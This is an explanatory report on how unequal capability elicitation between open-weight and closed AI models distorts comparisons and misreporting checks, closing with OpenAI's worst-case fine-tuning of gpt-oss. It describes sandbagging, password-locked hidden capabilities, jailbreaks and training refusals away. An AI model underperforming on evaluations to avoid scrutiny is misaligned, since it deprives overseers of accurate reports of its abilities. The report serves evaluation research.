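# Unequal capability elicitation: open-weight models that outsiders can fine-tune and closed models they reach only through an API

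## What elicitation is and how outsiders reach open and closed models

Capability elicitation is the work of getting an AI model to perform as well as it can on a test. A tester may reword the question, give the model tools, let it try many times, remove its tendency to refuse, or train it further. The steps available depend on the tester's access to the model. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama family. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, stays under its developer's control, and outsiders send it questions through an application programming interface (API). Scores from the two kinds of model often appear side by side, although the testers had very unequal means of eliciting each model's best performance.

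The scores at issue come mostly from dangerous-capability evaluations. The Washington think tank CSIS describes these in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) as tests of what a model enables a particular actor to do, and counts a skill as dangerous only when it weakens a real constraint on a path to harm. Testers cannot stage the harm, so they use stand-ins. The UK's AI Security Institute lists the ones it relies on in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*: question sets that software grades automatically, "capture the flag" tasks in which a model must find a string hidden in a target computer, experts who probe the model by hand, and studies that compare people using the model with people using ordinary tools such as internet search. The institute warns against drawing strong claims from the automated tests alone. But those are the tests cheap enough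 to run on dozens of models, so they supply most of the scores that people compare.

### Two readings of a low score

A model that solves three out of forty capture-the-flag tasks may lack the skill, or it may have refused half the tasks, run out of attempts, or struggled with a command line that the tester had set up badly. The score alone doesn't show whether the model lacks the ability or the tester failed to elicit it.

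The second reading is plausible. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) notes that people have repeatedly drawn hidden capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. It tests which techniques work by training models to hide a capability until the prompt contains a password, then trying to recover it by other means. Some researchers also worry about sandbagging, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a model performing below its capabilities on an evaluation, possibly to avoid further scrutiny.

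Elicitation can greatly change how well a model performs. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capability, cites a finding by the research organisation METR that changing the elicitation affected results on certain agentic tasks (tasks in which a model acts over many steps) far more than changing the model version. METR's evaluation guide includes advice on estimating capability when elicitation may have fallen short. *Frontier Lag* concludes that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation used is only a claim about one testing configuration.

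Scores can also be too high. If a tester tunes prompts on the same tasks used in the test, the model looks more capable than it is. The AI Security Institute guards against this by using separate tasks for elicitation and testing.

### From better prompts to further training

The main elicitation steps, in rough order of the access they need, are these:

1. Prompting. The tester words the request better, for instance by asking the model to break a long problem into stages before answering.
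2. Tools and scaffolding. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools and feeds the results back. One example is a command line with a loop that returns error messages, so that the model can repair its own script.
3. More attempts or more tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and a larger allowance lets it reason for longer. A tester might generate twenty answers and keep the best.
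4. Removal of refusals. The tester obtains or makes a version that answers a question about toxins which the ordinary version declines.
5. Supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and in the supervised kind the model learns from worked examples, such as biology questions paired with expert answers.
6. Reinforcement learning. Here the model learns from rewards. Each time it captures a flag, say, training adjusts its parameters to make the successful behaviour more likely.

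Anyone who can send queries can take the first three steps. The last two change the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour, so whoever controls the parameters must carry out these steps or permit them.

Removing refusals fits the order less neatly because there are several ways to do it. A tester with ordinary access can write a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the safeguards. A tester who can fine-tune the model can train the refusals away. The developer can also supply a helpful-only model, a version trained or retrained not to refuse harmful requests. The developer may have to build this version specially. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that developers may train a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time, which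 leaves no earlier copy without refusals.

There is no sharp line between fine-tuning that elicits a capability and fine-tuning that teaches a new one. A short run on a few hundred examples probably brings out what the model already knew, while a long reinforcement-learning run may add new skill. Evaluators count both as elicitation because the distinction hardly matters when estimating what a malicious actor could get out of the model. It does matter when comparing two models, because if one had the long run and the other had only good prompts, the difference between their scores includes whatever the training added.

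There is also no agreed standard for how much elicitation effort is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to fine-tune and scaffold its models, and to scale the effort to the resources of the actors it worries about. The reviewers scored this at 75% and asked for specifics, such as how much compute the fine-tuning would use. Without those specifics, two developers could both keep the promise while putting very different amounts of effort into elicitation.

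### Where the safeguards sit

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, define an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. Most developers of such models don't release the training data or training pipeline, so most of these models are not "open source" in the full sense. A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

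Developers use two kinds of safeguards. Model-level safeguards are refusal behaviour trained into the parameters. System-level safeguards operate outside the model and consist of input filters, output classifiers (small models that flag dangerous text), and controls on who may hold an account. A closed model normally has both. An open-weight developer can publish its filters along with the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave them off.

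Refusal training is part of the released weights, but current versions are not robust. Tse and colleagues review evidence that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it, and that even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken it. A competent tester of an open-weight model can therefore expect to get past refusals altogether. A tester of a closed model may be unable to tell a refusal trained into the model from a block by a separate classifier, since both produce an unhelpful answer that is scored as a failure.

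### Four routes to a model

An outside evaluator can work with downloaded weights, the public API, hosted fine-tuning, or a special version that the developer chooses to provide. In hosted fine-tuning, the developer trains a copy of the model for the customer on its own servers, within limits it sets.

| Route | Prompts, tools, repeated attempts | Removal of refusals | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
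|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public API | Yes, within usage limits and filters | Only by jailbreak | No | No |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Yes, within usage limits and filters | Sometimes, if the training data passes moderation | Yes, on data the developer accepts | Only if the service offers it |
| Developer-granted version | Yes | Yes, if the grant covers a helpful-only model with filters off | Only if granted | Only if granted |

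The top row overstates what most testers can do, because an entry of "yes" means only that they are permitted to do it. Tse and colleagues observe that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise. A university group with one machine may be allowed to run reinforcement learning on a frontier-sized model but be unable to do so. Published scores therefore reflect the resources the testers had.

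Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that safeguards on a public API can hide a model's full capabilities, and that rate limits may stop a tester from collecting enough runs for a statistically significant result. They expect wider access to reduce false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous capability. They also expect fewer false positives, because evaluators with more time and context can rerun doubtful results.

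The versions that developers grant to testers vary most. The AI Security Institute says a good evaluation needs the helpful-only model as well as the one the public will use, a way to turn safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning access. A tester may get only part of this. Charnock and colleagues classify querying a helpful-only model as "black-box" access, the shallowest kind, because the tester sees outputs but cannot train anything. Such a tester has dealt with refusals but still cannot take the last two steps on the list.

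Tse and colleagues write that tests that only send inputs and read outputs give a lower bound on a model's worst-case behaviour, while tests that modify the model give tighter upper bounds. "Upper bound" is too strong, because a better-funded team might raise a score that one fine-tuning run failed to raise. Still, a score from the public API is usually further below the model's ceiling than a score from competent retraining.

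### Testing before and after safeguards

A developer can use all four columns of the table for its own closed model, and can test the model with or without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues argue that it should run both tests and report both results. Testing without safeguards estimates what someone could do with unrestricted access, for example after stealing the weights, while testing with them estimates what someone could do through the product. A dangerous model that refuses reliably may be fit for a guarded API but unfit for open release. A harmless model that answers every dangerous request may be safe to release, but its developer has learned that the safeguards will not be enough for a more capable model.

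Their demonstration used only the public versions of four closed models from 2024. To estimate capability, they chose about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were relevant to weapons but mild enough that the models almost never refused. They then had one model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against 55% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and the other three with 10–15%. That is only four to six requests each, so the differences among those three mean little, but GPT-4o's rate is clearly higher. o1 and GPT-4o looked about equally capable until safeguards were taken into account.

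Accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry questions is a weak proxy for the ability to help make a weapon, and Bowen and colleagues do not present their results as a safety assessment. They also retrained open-weight Llama 3 models to be helpful-only. Refusals fell sharply while accuracy on the multiple-choice questions held steady, so in that case at least, refusals had masked knowledge the models still had.

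One objection to measuring a model both with and without safeguards is that a developer needs only one sound argument for safety, so if the model cannot do harm without safeguards, there is no need to measure them. Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations also guide planning for later, more capable models. Anyone comparing models across companies has a more immediate reason to want both results, because a table built from the disclosures Bowen and colleagues surveyed would have mixed different quantities under one heading. Google had reported dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it refused, and OpenAI had reported both results for o1. They found no detailed dangerous-capability results for the DeepSeek and Qwen models.

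### Why anyone compares the two kinds

One purpose of elicitation is to estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Tse and colleagues recommend basing the scrutiny of open releases on this gap, with the most intensive testing and outside audits for those that exceed the closed frontier and only simplified evaluation for those well below it. The estimate can be wrong if only the open model is fine-tuned. For example, an open model that scores 50 after fine-tuning seems to lead a closed model that scores 45 through its public API. But if the same fine-tuning would have raised the closed model's score to 60, the open model is actually ten points behind.

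The other purpose is to check a developer's own figures. Outsiders usually cannot repeat a developer's tests on a closed model, but they can judge whether the published score is plausible given how other models perform. For instance, they can fit a trend model that predicts a dangerous-capability score from general capability, then look at the residual, the gap between the reported score and the predicted one. The result also depends on whether everyone put equal effort into eliciting their models' capabilities.

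Risk management can justify unequal elicitation. Tse and colleagues want evaluators to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, but say that a closed model can be judged as deployed, with its refusals and monitoring in place. This is reasonable for a decision about release, because an attacker would face those conditions unless they stole the closed model's weights. But if the results are used to compare the models' capabilities, the comparison is unequal by design.

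*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) takes a stricter view, arguing that closed models generally don't come with enough information for reliable comparison, so researchers should not choose one over an open-weight model on reported performance alone. This judgement applies to closed models as they are currently offered. A developer can give a particular tester more access or information by supplying a helpful-only version, disclosing how it ran its own tests, or allowing the tester to fine-tune.

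## How unequal elicitation produces a residual that looks like misreporting

To check a developer's score for a closed model on a dangerous-capability test, outsiders start with a calibration set of, say, thirty open-weight models, each with a measure of general capability and a score on the same test. They fit a line, the trend model, to these points and use it to predict the score of a model with the closed model's general capability. The residual is the reported score minus this prediction. A large negative residual suggests that the developer has understated what its model can do.

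The residual suggests misreporting only if general capability closely predicts the dangerous-capability score, so that an odd result stands out, and if the testers elicited the closed model about as strongly as the calibration models. The first condition holds fairly well. The second fails if testers fine-tuned the open models and the closed model's score came from prompting alone.

### How well general capability predicts other scores

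Most research on predicting one benchmark score from others aims to avoid running every test. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) sorts the methods for filling in a missing score into three groups: predicting one task from others, predicting a score from a few underlying capability measures, and completing a partly empty table of models and benchmarks. All of these methods use whole-test averages, so they can't distinguish an average lowered by refusals from one lowered by wrong answers.

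Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, measured the capability of 77 open models from 21 families by applying principal component analysis to their benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sums of scores along which models differ most. The first component, roughly an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation. They then used the first three components to predict performance on further tests. For two benchmarks of agentic tasks, they fitted the same kind of prediction to chat models, held back the top tenth, and accurately predicted GPT-4's results from models that had scored well below it. So a trend fitted on weaker models can correctly predict a stronger closed model's score. But both benchmarks were standardised, and nobody had fine-tuned the weaker models for the test while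 only prompting GPT-4.

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the model-benchmark pairs, and found that two numbers per model largely determine its scores. When they hid half of each model's known scores, their method recovered them with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. The scores came from tests with different prompts, reasoning budgets and harnesses (the software that runs a test), and they note that changing the harness alone can move a score by more than five points. Their method therefore predicts the score expected from public results, which may differ from the score in a controlled test.

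Dangerous knowledge also tends to rise with general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) computed a general capability score for 26 chat models from twelve ordinary benchmarks and compared it with results on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks. The rank correlations were 87.5% for biology, 81.1% for chemistry and 86.0% for cybersecurity. (The paper reports them as negative because it scores models with more hazardous knowledge as less safe.) WMDP tests knowledge, so these figures are weaker evidence about agentic tasks such as breaking into a computer.

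Some models deviate from the trend for reasons other than misreporting. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) summarised each model's capability as a single number and looked at where predictions from that number failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images. They read this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different things. Epoch AI's essay *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the same pattern as a second dimension in the data, typical of Anthropic's models, that combines strength at agentic tasks with relative weakness at vision and mathematics. That dimension was only borderline significant. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found a second factor that separates kinds of task, with the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym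 near one extreme. If a developer puts little effort into such skills, all its models will tend to score below the trend, just as they would if it habitually understated its scores.

The calibration set needs to be reasonably large. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found a correlation of 0.85 between one safety benchmark and a general knowledge test across its first nine models, but only 0.16 across twenty. Including models released over many years can also make the fit look better than it is. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. A trend that distinguishes a 2019 model from a 2025 one may not help much in comparing two models released within a few months of each other.

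### Item response theory and CAISI's scale

The check needs a scale of general capability, but models rarely take all the same tests. Item response theory, developed for exams, estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, so an examiner can compare students who took different exams.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, uses the simplest version. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of a Chinese open-weight model, assigns a capability θ to each model and a difficulty δ to each task. The probability p that the model solves the task is then

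p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Solving for θ − δ gives ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of success, or log-odds. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has log-odds of 0 and succeeds half the time.

CAISI plots capability on a stretched version of this scale, where 400 points equal a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task. The natural logarithm of ten is about 2.303, so one unit of log-odds is 400 / 2.303, or about 174 points. If a model solves half the tasks at some level of difficulty, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves 91% of those tasks, and a model 800 points higher has odds of 100 to 1 and solves 99%.

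CAISI fitted its overall scale to 35 models on 15 benchmarks and fitted cyber tasks separately. An analyst could plot the cyber figure against the overall one and look for models below the trend. But the equation has no term for elicitation, so if a tester gives a model a poor scaffold on every task, the fit returns a lower θ, just as it would for a less able model.

Ho and colleagues, and the capabilities index that grew out of their work, add a slope for each benchmark because some tests separate models more sharply than others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, about 145 on the index. A model rated 150 should score 59% on the benchmark with the shallow slope and 72% on the steeper one. Each benchmark therefore has its own S-shaped curve of score against capability. In log-odds, the curve becomes a straight line, a + b·x, where x is capability, and this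 line is the trend model needed for the check.

### The residual formula

For any model, open or closed, write the reported score in log-odds as

reported score = a + b·x + e − m + noise.

Here x is general capability, and a + b·x is the score a model of that capability would get with no special elicitation. The elicitation gain, e, is the amount that elicitation adds to that score. The understatement, m, is zero for an honest developer, positive for one that reports less than its evidence supports, and negative for one that overstates. The noise includes run-to-run variation and the specialisation described above.

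Suppose independent testers measured the calibration models, so that m is zero for all of them. The analyst sees each model's x and its score, but not its e. If the gains do not vary systematically with capability, the fit folds their average into the intercept, and the fitted line is (a + average e) + b·x. Subtract the line's prediction from the closed model's reported score, and a and b·x cancel:

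residual = (e of the closed model − average e of the calibration set) − m + noise.

The bracketed term is the difference in elicitation. If a closed model's testers elicited it less strongly than the calibration models were elicited, it gets a negative residual even when its developer is honest.

If the calibration scores come from developers' own reports, the residual also depends on the average m of the calibration set, so the check can only find developers that understate more than their peers do. This matters in practice because most of the public scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected come from developers' materials.

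Log-odds are more practical than percentage points because a residual in percentage points looks small near the top of the range, whatever its cause. For example, a log-odds gain of 0.6 raises a score of 50% by 14.6 percentage points but a score of 95% by only 2.2. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared seven ways of transforming scores and found log-odds among the most accurate. Multiple-choice scores also need to be corrected for guessing, which yields 25% when there are four options.

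Elicitation differences of 0.6 or more are realistic. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted that success rates on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in early 2026 would be 55% with low elicitation and 85% with high elicitation. The difference is about 1.5 in log-odds, or about 266 points on CAISI's scale. These were forecasts for one benchmark, so they give only a rough idea of how large elicitation differences can be.

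### Two illustrations

The numbers in the following table are invented. In both cases the closed model's capability gives a + b·x = 0.4, and the noise is zero.

| | Illustration 1: honest developer | Illustration 2: understating developer |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain of the calibration models | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Predicted score, in log-odds | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Predicted score | 76.9% | 64.6% |
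| Gain of the closed model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Understatement, m | 0 | 0.6 |
| Reported score, in log-odds | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.4 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.6 |
| Reported score | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Residual, in log-odds | −0.6 | 0 |

In the first illustration, testers fine-tuned the open models, while the closed model received only modest prompting. The closed model falls 12.3 percentage points short of the prediction, or about 104 points on CAISI's scale. This gap is well over twice the median error that Zeng and Papailiopoulos report, so an analyst would reasonably want an explanation, even though the developer published exactly what it measured.

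The calibration models in the second illustration are open models tested as released. The developer elicited its own model strongly and obtained 76.9%, but published 64.6%. The published score lies exactly on the line because the 12.3-point understatement cancels the gain from stronger elicitation. An analyst who took a zero residual as a sign of honesty would miss the understatement.

The second case could easily arise, because a developer can fine-tune its own model and remove its refusals, while an outside group testing thirty open models on a small budget may do little more than prompt them.

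### Why more data does not separate the two causes

Suppose every calibration model is open and fine-tuned, and every tested model is closed and only prompted. The open models' scores determine the slope and height of the calibration line, and the closed models' scores determine how far below it they lie. The formula has two unknowns that could produce this gap, unequal elicitation and misreporting, but the data give only one number for their combined effect.

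A gap of −0.6 could mean that the closed models received 0.6 less elicitation than the open ones and their developers reported honestly. It could also mean that elicitation was equal and the developers understated their models' capabilities by 0.6, or that each factor contributed 0.3. The developers might even have elicited their models more strongly than anyone elicited the open ones, by 0.4, and understated their capabilities by 1.0. All these combinations fit the scores equally well, so statisticians would call the elicitation difference and the understatement unidentified.

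Testing more closed models or using more tasks gives a more precise estimate of the −0.6 gap, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each of the two causes. A larger study can even be more misleading, because a narrow confidence interval around −0.6 looks like strong evidence of misreporting when it is only strong evidence of a gap.

The capability scales also have an identification problem, but it is harmless. Ho and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark to zero by convention. Treating the elicitation difference as zero is also a convention, but that choice determines whether a developer is accused of misreporting. Dividing the gap properly between elicitation and misreporting requires information from outside the fit, such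 as a record of how each model was elicited or a test of some models under both conditions.

Comparing closed developers with one another does not avoid the problem, because each company elicits its own model for the score it publishes, and no common standard makes their efforts equal. If outsiders reach two companies' models only through an API, and one company's models fall 0.6 below the line while the other's fall on it, the first company looks suspicious. Unequal elicitation could produce that gap without any misreporting, and differences in specialisation would leave the same pattern.

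Whether a low score counts as misreporting, as defined here, depends on which tests the developer ran. A developer that ran a weak and a strong version of a test and published only the weak result has misreported, because its own evidence supports a higher score. If it never ran the strong version, it has no such evidence, and its low score counts as a low e, even if it avoided the stronger test on purpose. Outsiders see the same number in both cases. Deliberate under-elicitation may be just as objectionable, but the evidence for it would be a thin testing programme rather than an unpublished result.

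Even with equal elicitation, a flag like this needs careful interpretation. Ho and colleagues built a related detector that uses a bend in a fitted trend to spot a sudden acceleration in AI progress. On simulated data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, which would be sensible for a residual too.

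### When the elicitation gain changes with capability

The formula assumed that elicitation helps weak and strong models equally, but Ruan and colleagues have evidence that it may not. They tested base models on school mathematics problems with plain prompts, with chain-of-thought prompts, which include worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and by combining the answers from five chains of reasoning. Using a separate curve for each method, they found that the benefit of chain-of-thought grew markedly as models became more capable, while the trend for combining answers was much weaker. The benefit of chain-of-thought increased with general knowledge and coding ability, but not necessarily with common-sense reasoning.

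If the gain rises with capability, the stronger calibration models improve more than the weaker ones, and the slope of the fitted line increases. If the gain falls with capability, the slope decreases. In either case, subtracting the calibration set's average gain no longer corrects the prediction, because the prediction includes the gain that the fitted line implies at the closed model's capability. Closed models are often more capable than the best open ones, so the analyst has to extend the line beyond the data, where an error in the slope distorts the prediction most.

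In the first illustration, the way gain varies with x can change the apparent shortfall considerably, even when the closed model and its reported score stay the same. Suppose the closed model is two units of x above the average calibration model, whose gain is 0.8. If the gain rises by 0.2 per unit, the line gives the closed model a gain of 1.2 and a predicted score of 83.2%, so the honest developer appears to be 18.6 points short. If the gain falls by 0.2 per unit, the predicted score is 69.0% and the apparent shortfall is only 4.4 points.

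The direction of the tilt may differ between techniques. Fine-tuning could help small models most, by teaching them a format or procedure that larger ones already follow, or large models most, by bringing out knowledge that small ones lack. Researchers can't infer the direction for fine-tuning or refusal removal from results on chain-of-thought prompting. They have to measure it directly in experiments on open models of different sizes.

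### Refusals and uneven elicitation across tests

General benchmarks depend on elicitation too. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 came out 5–10% lower without the answer format that the developer recommends. If g is the elicitation gain on the general benchmarks, measured in units of x, the formula becomes

residual = (e of the closed model − average e) − b·(g of the closed model − average g) − m + noise.

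A better scaffold that improves every test raises both e and g, so the closed model moves up and to the right on the chart, roughly along the line, and much of the effect on its residual cancels. Elicitation that improves only one of the two shifts the residual. For example, a developer can lower its own residual without misreporting anything if it runs the general benchmarks in its announcement with the largest reasoning budget and its dangerous-capability tests with a smaller one.

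Refusals are the clearest example of an effect on only one measure. A model trained to decline dangerous requests will decline some questions about pathogens or exploits but almost none about algebra. Its score on dangerous capabilities falls while its general score hardly changes, so the whole loss appears in the residual.

Suppose a model would solve 76.9% of the tasks in a test if it attempted them all, but it refuses 16% of them regardless of difficulty. It then scores 64.6%, the reported score in the first illustration, so refusing about one task in six is enough to produce the entire apparent understatement. In log-odds, the same refusal rate lowers scores more for stronger models, which also changes the slope of the line. The drop is 0.3 for a model that would otherwise score 50% and 1.1 for one that would otherwise score 90%.

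General capability poorly predicts how often a model will refuse. Ren and colleagues found only weak to moderate correlations, between 28% and 43%, between general capability and resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, and the more capable models were somewhat less resistant. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents behave unsafely, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their general quality ratings. Neither study directly measures refusals on a capability test, but both suggest that the trend model cannot correct for refusals through x.

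The size of the effect depends on the test and the type of safeguard. In the chemistry experiment by Bowen and colleagues, mild multiple-choice questions drew almost no refusals, while open-ended requests drew many. A check that uses multiple-choice knowledge tests is therefore less exposed to refusals than one that uses agentic hacking tasks or requests for laboratory procedures. CAISI tested the capabilities of the leading closed models with system-level safeguards switched off, but it left the refusal training in place in every model, open or closed, so refusals could still lower some scores.

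## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss and its comparison with o3

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it, to see what an attacker might do with the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which is the fullest published case of strong elicitation of an open-weight model. The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed reasoning model from OpenAI, and with three Chinese open-weight models, but did not retrain o3 or the Chinese models. This unequal treatment can produce a misleading residual, but the researchers describe how they treated each model in enough detail for a reader to work out which results are affected.

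Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, but Wallace and colleagues object that a determined attacker would retrain the model first. OpenAI wanted to know whether such retraining could bring gpt-oss up to the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, but was already treating the newer, closed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry.

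### The assumed attacker and the training

The attacker in this scenario has a seven-figure compute budget in US dollars, strong reinforcement-learning skills, and the means to collect specialist training data, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, which few outside evaluators could match. METR (2025), which reviewed the method, gives an example of how a stronger actor could fall outside OpenAI's threat model. In that example, a biology start-up does major retraining for its own purposes and then releases the new weights for others to build on.

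The researchers removed refusals with a further stage of reinforcement learning. The model then refused almost no unsafe prompts, and with a little tuning it kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also trained a biology version on specialist material and taught it to search the web as part of its reasoning. They trained a cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a command line and web access. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training, so the main cyber score comes from tasks the model had not trained on.

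OpenAI also tested a version of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests but had no training in either domain. Comparing it with the other versions shows how much of a gain came from removing refusals alone.

### What each model received

The other models got much less attention, and the treatment of o3 differed between the two domains.

| Model and domain | Refusals | Tools | Training for the domain |
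|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, biology version | Near zero after training | Web browsing, with extra practice | Yes |
| gpt-oss, cyber version | None on these tests, even before training | Command line and web browsing | Yes |
| o3 in biology | Helpful-only version | Web browsing | No |
| o3 in cyber | Deployed version, which refused 0.7% of the time | Command line | No |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking in biology | Refusal training intact, with jailbreaks on one test | None in OpenAI's own tests | No |

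Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that for the other open-weight models "we are underestimating their true worst-case capabilities", and say they did not have the capacity to fine-tune every model in the comparison. As a partial substitute, they tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate what browsing and further tuning could add to an open model. Its results may well reflect the benefit of good search tools, but are less likely to reflect that of training aimed at dangerous biology, which Perplexity had no reason to do.

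Because the question was about risk, the researchers used a helpful-only o3, which they treat as an upper bound on what someone could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. This is a sensible proxy for what an attacker who can only send queries could get, but it does not show what o3 could do with the same biology training as gpt-oss.

The case for leaving the open models untouched is weaker. An attacker with a seven-figure budget could also retrain Kimi K2, so that possibility was part of the risk before gpt-oss came out. The researchers tested the released version of Kimi K2, without browsing. This understates the existing risk and overstates how much gpt-oss added to it. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, the error is on the cautious side.

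### The biology results

OpenAI's own biology tests were four sets of questions, most of them harmless stand-ins for steps in making a biological weapon. The last two columns of the table compare the fully trained gpt-oss with the other models.

| Test | What it asks for | Expert baseline | Against o3 | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
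| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice answers on know-how that specialists rarely write down | 80% | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in protocols that are not online | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly above all three |

The effect of elicitation is most obvious on Gryphon Free Response. The released gpt-oss scores 0 because it refuses to answer, but after training it exceeds the expert baseline. A score of 0 has no finite log-odds, so it couldn't go into the trend model without some adjustment.

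The other open models also refused on this test, but the researchers used jailbreaks and discarded refusals until they had answers to grade. Comparing the released gpt-oss with those models on this one test would therefore be unfair to gpt-oss. Even within a single study, unequal elicitation can favor different models depending on which version of a model the analyst picks from the chart.

On the two protocol tests, gpt-oss stayed below the expert baselines even after training aimed at the skill they measure. Its one-point lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge means little. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss lists o3 as the highest scorer on that test as well. The card's scores are for the release version of gpt-oss, while the study used a slightly earlier one, so the two sets of scores are not exactly comparable.

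SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran a further four automated tests with OpenAI. On average across these, the trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and some 3 to 5 percentage points better than a DeepSeek R1 that could browse the web. SecureBio's wider assessment also included longer design tasks and probing by hand. According to OpenAI, it found the trained gpt-oss generally better than R1, which nobody had fine-tuned, but behind o3 in overall reliability and depth. So the tie with o3 may be partly a feature of short automated questions. The figure for R1 is doubtful for a different reason, which OpenAI gives itself: the software that let R1 browse introduced some uncertainty. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 came out too late for these tests. (SecureBio has since had helpful-only access to a closed model as well, as SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*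 describes.)

One comparison in the study is close to fair, because gpt-oss and the other open models were elicited to roughly the same low level. OpenAI also ran the released gpt-oss without browsing, which it calls the condition most similar to that of the other open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models scored at or near the level of gpt-oss in this condition. OpenAI adds that no single open model was consistently ahead of the others. The headline figures, by contrast, compare a strongly elicited gpt-oss with weakly elicited competitors.

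### Why training helped in biology and hardly at all in cyber

The cyber training slightly raised gpt-oss's score on professional capture-the-flag challenges, by an amount within the error bars. OpenAI reported that the result was 3 percentage points below o3's. Every model had twelve attempts at each challenge and got credit if at least one succeeded. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, where a model has to chain several steps into a complete attack. No model solved any of these unaided, so these results can't show whether the training helped or which model is better.

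Wallace and colleagues trace most of the biology gain to the removal of refusals and to web browsing. Neither helped much in cyber. The original gpt-oss never refused a task on the cyber tests. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing was useful in only 4%. (The researchers had blocked websites with solutions to the challenges.) The other possible source of gains was practice on hacking challenges, but most of the model's failures had little to do with cyber knowledge. It misjudged time limits, made errors in calling its tools, ignored hints and gave up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general agentic work before release, so a little more training on hacking challenges did not fix these problems.

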